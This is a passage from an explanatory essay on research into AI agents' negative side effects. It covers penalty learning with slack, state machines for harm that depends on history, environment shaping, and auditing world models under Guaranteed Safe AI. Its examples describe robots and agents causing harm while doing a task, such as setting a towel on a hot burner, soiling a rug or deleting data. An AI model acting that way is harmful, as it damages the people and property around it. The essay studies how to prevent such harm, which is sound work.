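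With a slack of 0.04, the robot would put the towel on the hot burner no matter how large the penalty was, because its task takes priority within that limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues designed the method for undesirable but tolerable effects, such as a dirty rug, and say that dangerous effects may need a different order of priorities. In their tests with avoidable harm, the slack needed was typically within 15 percent of the task's expected cost.

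Learning from the penalty also depends on the vocabulary. When the researchers removed floor type from the state, the robot could no longer tell a rug from bare floor, so the same state and action sometimes brought a penalty and sometimes didn't. The robot then had trouble learning what to avoid. A missing fact for fire matters less with this method, because the penalty can stand in for it, but the robot must still be able to detect the conditions in which fire occurs.

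### Harm that depends on history

Some harm depends on a series of actions. A passenger might accept a car splashing through one puddle but object if it does so all the way home. A penalty for each action can't express this unless the state includes a count of earlier splashes.

In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues add a small learned state machine that tracks the relevant history. It moves between a handful of internal states as the car drives, and at the end classifies the trip as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. The planner considers both the machine's state and the car's, so it can predict how the next action would affect the classification.

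In a box-pushing task, the machine learned from 75 labeled runs and classified about 91 percent of new runs correctly, using eight internal states. In a driving task, it learned from 300 labeled runs and classified about 89 percent of new runs correctly, using seven states. The original box-pushing policy caused severe harm in 95 percent of simulated runs. With a slack of 15 percent, the new method found no acceptable policy for that task, but with 20 percent it found one that caused no harm in 10,000 runs. In the driving task, a slack of 15 percent was enough to eliminate the harm.

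The earlier penalty method barely improved on the original policies, even with a perfect description of the harm, partly because it can't represent history and partly because it limits how much slack it can use in each state. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a total slack of 5, it allows a sacrifice of only (1 − 0.99) × 5 = 0.05 in each state. It would therefore never let a robot protect the rug by wrapping the box if that required a sacrifice of 5. The new method can use the whole slack on one action.

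Semi-random exploration produced the training runs, so the results don't show how well people would label them. A designer also has to choose which features the machine can use, such as speed, puddles and nearby pedestrians. If the designer leaves out puddles, the machine can't take them into account.

### Changing the environment

A person can sometimes remove the danger without correcting the robot at all. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The robot shows a few examples of how it would perform its task, and the person picks the change to the surroundings with the greatest benefit:

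```
benefit = reduction in expected harm − cost of the change
```

The robot then plans again. If it can no longer complete its task within the slack, the person undoes the change and tries another.

In the kitchen, a person could replace the cotton towel with a fireproof one. The robot would still take the short route and put the towel on a hot burner, but nothing would burn. This works even if the robot's vocabulary has no fact for fire, because only the person needs to understand the danger. Railway made a similar change when it gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions, which they can do regardless of what an agent believed about the command.

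Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the idea using a program in place of a person. In the box-pushing task, the program could choose among 24 changes, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving a vase into a corner. After at most five example runs, it found a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's policy. Learning from feedback failed in the same task, partly because the robot's state included no information about the rug.

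Surveys suggest that users are generally willing to make small changes of this kind. But a change that helps with one task can interfere with another task or with a second robot. Users also have to predict what the robot will do from a few examples, and may miss a danger that arises only in rare circumstances.

### Whether reviewers notice omissions

None of these experiments measured how often people notice that something is missing from a learned model. Programs with access to the correct answer supplied the example plans, preference labels and feedback, so the results show only what a robot can do with good answers. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that people respond slowly and make mistakes.

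Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a benchmark with 67,000 human judgments of generated videos, in which people reliably recognized physical impossibilities. Almost anyone would notice a ball passing through a wall, but a towel lying on a burner without catching fire looks ordinary, particularly if the picture doesn't show that the burner is hot. I expect people to find the first kind of error much more often, but testing this would require removing known effects from correct models and counting how many of the omissions reviewers miss.

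### Auditing a model before proving safety

Some proposals would rely much more on this kind of review. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People can check the proof, but it applies to the real world only if the world model is right, so they must also be able to audit the model.

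Critics object that the real world is too complicated for such a model, and that a proof offers no protection against anything the model leaves out. Proponents reply that the model needs only as much detail as the specification and the system's use require. It can also allow for a range of possible outcomes where its makers are unsure. For a kitchen robot, the proof could then cover both a burner that cools at once and one that stays hot.

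A range of outcomes doesn't help if nobody has thought of fire. Writing the specification separately offers some protection, because a rule against fire can't be checked in a model that has no fact for fire, and the mismatch would alert the auditors. If the specification doesn't mention fire either, the verifier can prove the three-step plan is safe.
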